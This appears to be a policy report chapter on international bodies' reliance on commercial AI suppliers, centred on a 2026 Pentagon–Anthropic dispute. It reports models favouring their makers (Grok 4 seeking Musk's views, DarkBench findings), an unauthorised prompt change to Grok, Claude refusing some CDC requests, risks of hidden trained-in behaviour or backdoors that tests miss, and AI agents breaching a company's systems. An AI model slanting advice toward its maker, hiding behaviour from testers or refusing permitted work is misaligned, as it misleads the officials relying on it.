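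Planted cases can't measure how often a testing system misses kinds of violations that nobody has imagined. This is a good reason for people to keep reading some of the approved runs, even though a random sample will usually contain no violations. A person who notices something strange can investigate it without first having a category for it, and testers can then add similar records to the next set of planted cases.

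## Governments' reliance on the companies they regulate

An institute could lose access to its AI grader within a year, even if planted test cases show that the grader rarely makes mistakes. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had built them into so many systems that it needed about seven months to remove them. An international body in the same position would have far fewer engineers and no authority over its supplier.

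### The dispute over Claude

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model the US government approved for its classified networks, under a July 2025 contract. The terms of use barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the talks that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

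Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

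Anthropic refused. The California order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* record what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for those that depend on it. Hegseth forbids military contractors any commercial activity with the company. |
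| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C., because the designation rests on two different laws. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation during the case. |
| 27 August | The California court rules against the government on most claims. |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. |
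| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

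The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, or see the Pentagon's prompts. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

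The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. Its majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a risk.

The California court's technical findings don't entirely remove that fear, because a company that can't access an installed model could still train new limits into the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch obvious refusals but could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Every supplier poses this risk, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

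The Pentagon's ban remains in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

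The designation is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. The Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Companies could not have known that from Hegseth's post in February.

### Interrupted supply

Many agencies lost access to Claude almost at once. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the models.

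The Pentagon took longer because Claude was part of larger systems, including Maven, a Palantir-run system that sorts and analyses intelligence. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but had stopped using Claude only by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC.

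The agencies' own government, not Anthropic, cut them off, and it also restricted the company in other ways. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A week later, Anthropic said the government had lifted a set of restrictions on Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, ending a separate dispute of several weeks (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

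The US president could try to stop an American company from supplying an AI tool to a UN secretariat, even though he can't order the secretariat to stop using it. The International Criminal Court has faced a similar problem. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

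The effect of an interruption in access to an AI tool depends on the task. Officials who lose a drafting assistant write more slowly, but if a treaty body loses the tool that analyses data centres' power use, a large site could finish a forbidden training run before the body finds a replacement. The body could still analyse the readings afterwards if the meters kept recording, so it should own the meters and store the data itself.

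A supplier's conditions of use can also interrupt work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the California court found no sign of malice. An international team testing whether models could help build biological weapons might face the same refusals and would then need the supplier's help to get past them.

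### Changes to the model

Most customers use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can replace it or change its instructions without asking them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A secretariat that had tested only the March version would have had the wrong error rate for the June version.

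Some changes to AI models are political. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the replies were absurd. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that made its summaries of South African policy slightly more hostile.

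The Pentagon had better protection than an ordinary customer. It ran fixed copies of Claude, which Anthropic could replace only by training a new model. Each new model then went through security testing and evaluation that Anthropic did not supervise.

### Confidential data

A government's questions to an AI model can reveal its plans. If a foreign ministry asks how to defend a limit of six inspections when it would accept eight, anyone who reads the question learns how far the ministry will compromise.

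In October 2026 researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

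According to Anthropic, a ministry's questions would have been safe. An attacker could still use the account details to learn which officials use Claude and whom to target next. The intrusion also shows that a supplier's security depends partly on software it buys from others, which customers have little chance to inspect.

A court can also order a supplier to hand over data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad. The UN's documents have legal immunity, but its lawyers would have to assert it, and they could do so only if they knew about the demand. Running the model on the UN's own computers, with no connection to the supplier, avoids most of these risks.

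### Influence over the rules

AI companies try to shape the laws that will govern them, as other industries do. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

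The bill shows what Anthropic wanted from Congress. It is not evidence that Claude would recommend the same policy, because a company's lobbyists and the people who train its models do different work. But a legislator who asked Claude to compare the two bills would have good reason to want it tested for bias toward Anthropic's position.

There is little direct evidence on whether models favour their makers when advising on AI policy, but they sometimes do so in other ways. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, found that some of them favoured their developers' products. In July 2025 Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had looked for the views of the company or its owner to align itself with them,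 and then changed the model's instructions. Researchers could see these searches, but a preference learned in training would leave no such trace.

A secretariat could test for itself whether a model favours its maker. It would give the model pairs of draft clauses, say that the maker wrote one and a rival wrote the other, and ask which is better. It would then repeat the question with the names swapped. Over 200 independent comparisons, a model unaffected by the names would choose the clause with its maker's name between about 43% and 57% of the time. A result of 65% would be strong evidence of favouritism. The secretariat should also publish a result of 51%, since it would rule out a large effect.

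A model with a perfect score could still prefer policies that suit its maker when nobody mentions the company. Comparing models from several companies would help if the companies' interests differed, but most of them may want the same answer on a question such as whether developers should need a licence. Human experts with no ties to the industry would make a better comparison.

A company can also gain influence even if its model is unbiased. If its engineers are the only people who understand a treaty body's monitoring software, the body will tend to consult them about what it can monitor, and then about what the treaty should require. To prevent this, the body needs enough technical staff of its own to challenge their advice.

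### Who can run or inspect a model

Any government with an internet connection can use a commercial model, but far fewer can run a strong one on their own computers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) found in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that the major cloud companies offered specialised AI chips in only about 30 countries. Governments elsewhere can rent chips abroad, but this puts their data under another state's laws.

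Inspecting a closed model requires its developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute and NIST have enough staff and standing to get that consent. Singapore's institute tested a Google model in August 2026 without seeing the model's weights. Most countries have no such institute. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to synthesise existing research, so it relies largely on tests that companies and a few national institutes choose to run and publish.

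Public institutions can build models, though smaller ones. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, together with its weights, training data and code. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

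or one-sixteenth of a 10²⁶ run. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but any government can check what went into it, which no leading company allows. That makes it attractive for sorting documents and other tasks that don't need the best model.

### Alternatives and their costs

A body that wants to depend less on one company has several options, and each deals with different parts of the problem.

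| Option | Interrupted supply | Unannounced changes | Exposure of data | Slant towards the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several commercial suppliers | Helps, unless one government controls them all | Makes changes easier to notice | Worse, since more companies hold data | Helps if their interests differ |
| Fixed version on the supplier's computers | Little help | Helps if the supplier keeps its word | No help | No help, but tests stay valid |
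| Fixed copy on the body's own computers | Helps until the licence ends | Prevents them | Helps a great deal | No help, but tests stay valid |
| Open-weight model on the body's own computers | Prevents the loss of existing copies | Prevents them | Helps a great deal | Remains possible, but easier to study |

Vincent reports that Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which protects it if one company falls behind or refuses a request. If the UN used the same three companies, all of its suppliers would be subject to one government. The UN would also need to test each model separately, and several models may share the same errors.

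A second supplier is useful only if the body can switch to it. The body could stop using its main supplier for a week each year and record what breaks. This would take some staff time, but it would be much less disruptive than discovering a hidden dependence during a crisis.

Contract terms can fix a model version, require several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, and give the customer time to test its replacement. They cost little, but a government order can override them. Fixed versions also become outdated. A monitoring tool from 2026 may not detect training methods used in 2028, and attackers will have had two years to learn its weaknesses. The body should therefore plan regular replacements and test each one on planted cases before adopting it.

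A company may also refuse to install its best model on somebody else's computers, because a thief could copy the weights. Anthropic agreed to this kind of installation for the Pentagon, a large customer with secure facilities. A small secretariat would have less to offer and might have to accept an older model.

**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download, avoid that negotiation. No one can remotely switch off a copy that runs on a disconnected computer. The hardware is affordable too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which just fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the body would want at least two in case one failed. The engineers to run and secure them would probably cost more than the machines over a few years.

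Secure systems can also be less useful. One US official told Vincent that he could do work in 20 minutes with Claude at home that took four hours on government systems, where he could not build agents. This is one person's estimate, but staff who find official tools that slow will be tempted to put confidential work into commercial ones.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a UN body that adopted one would depend on China instead of the United States. Beijing could not withdraw copies already in use, but the companies could stop releasing new models, and the body's tools would gradually become outdated. The models may also reflect the Chinese government's views. NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. NIST is part of the US government, a rival of China's, so the UN body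 should repeat the tests with current models and with narratives from several countries. Open weights make this easier because testers don't need the developer's permission, but the tests could still miss a backdoor.

For politically sensitive work, the body could run an American model and a Chinese one side by side and send their disagreements to human experts. Each country would then have less reason to suspect that the tool favoured the other. The body would have to run both models on its own computers to avoid exposing its data to companies in both countries.

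**Publicly run compute** could give poorer states access to models they can't host themselves. In 2025, the European Union announced plans to mobilise €20 billion for up to five very large AI computing sites. A shared facility for running existing models would cost a tiny fraction of that. The UN's International Computing Centre already serves many UN agencies, and a few servers there could support translation, document comparison and incident tracking for all of those agencies.

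Such a facility would still need chips from a few manufacturers, which the parties would have to trust. The host state could also cut off the facility's power or block repairs, so two sites in countries with different alliances would be safer. Member states would also have to agree on who gets priority when demand is high, because a government that had to wait behind its rivals during negotiations would soon go back to a commercial supplier.
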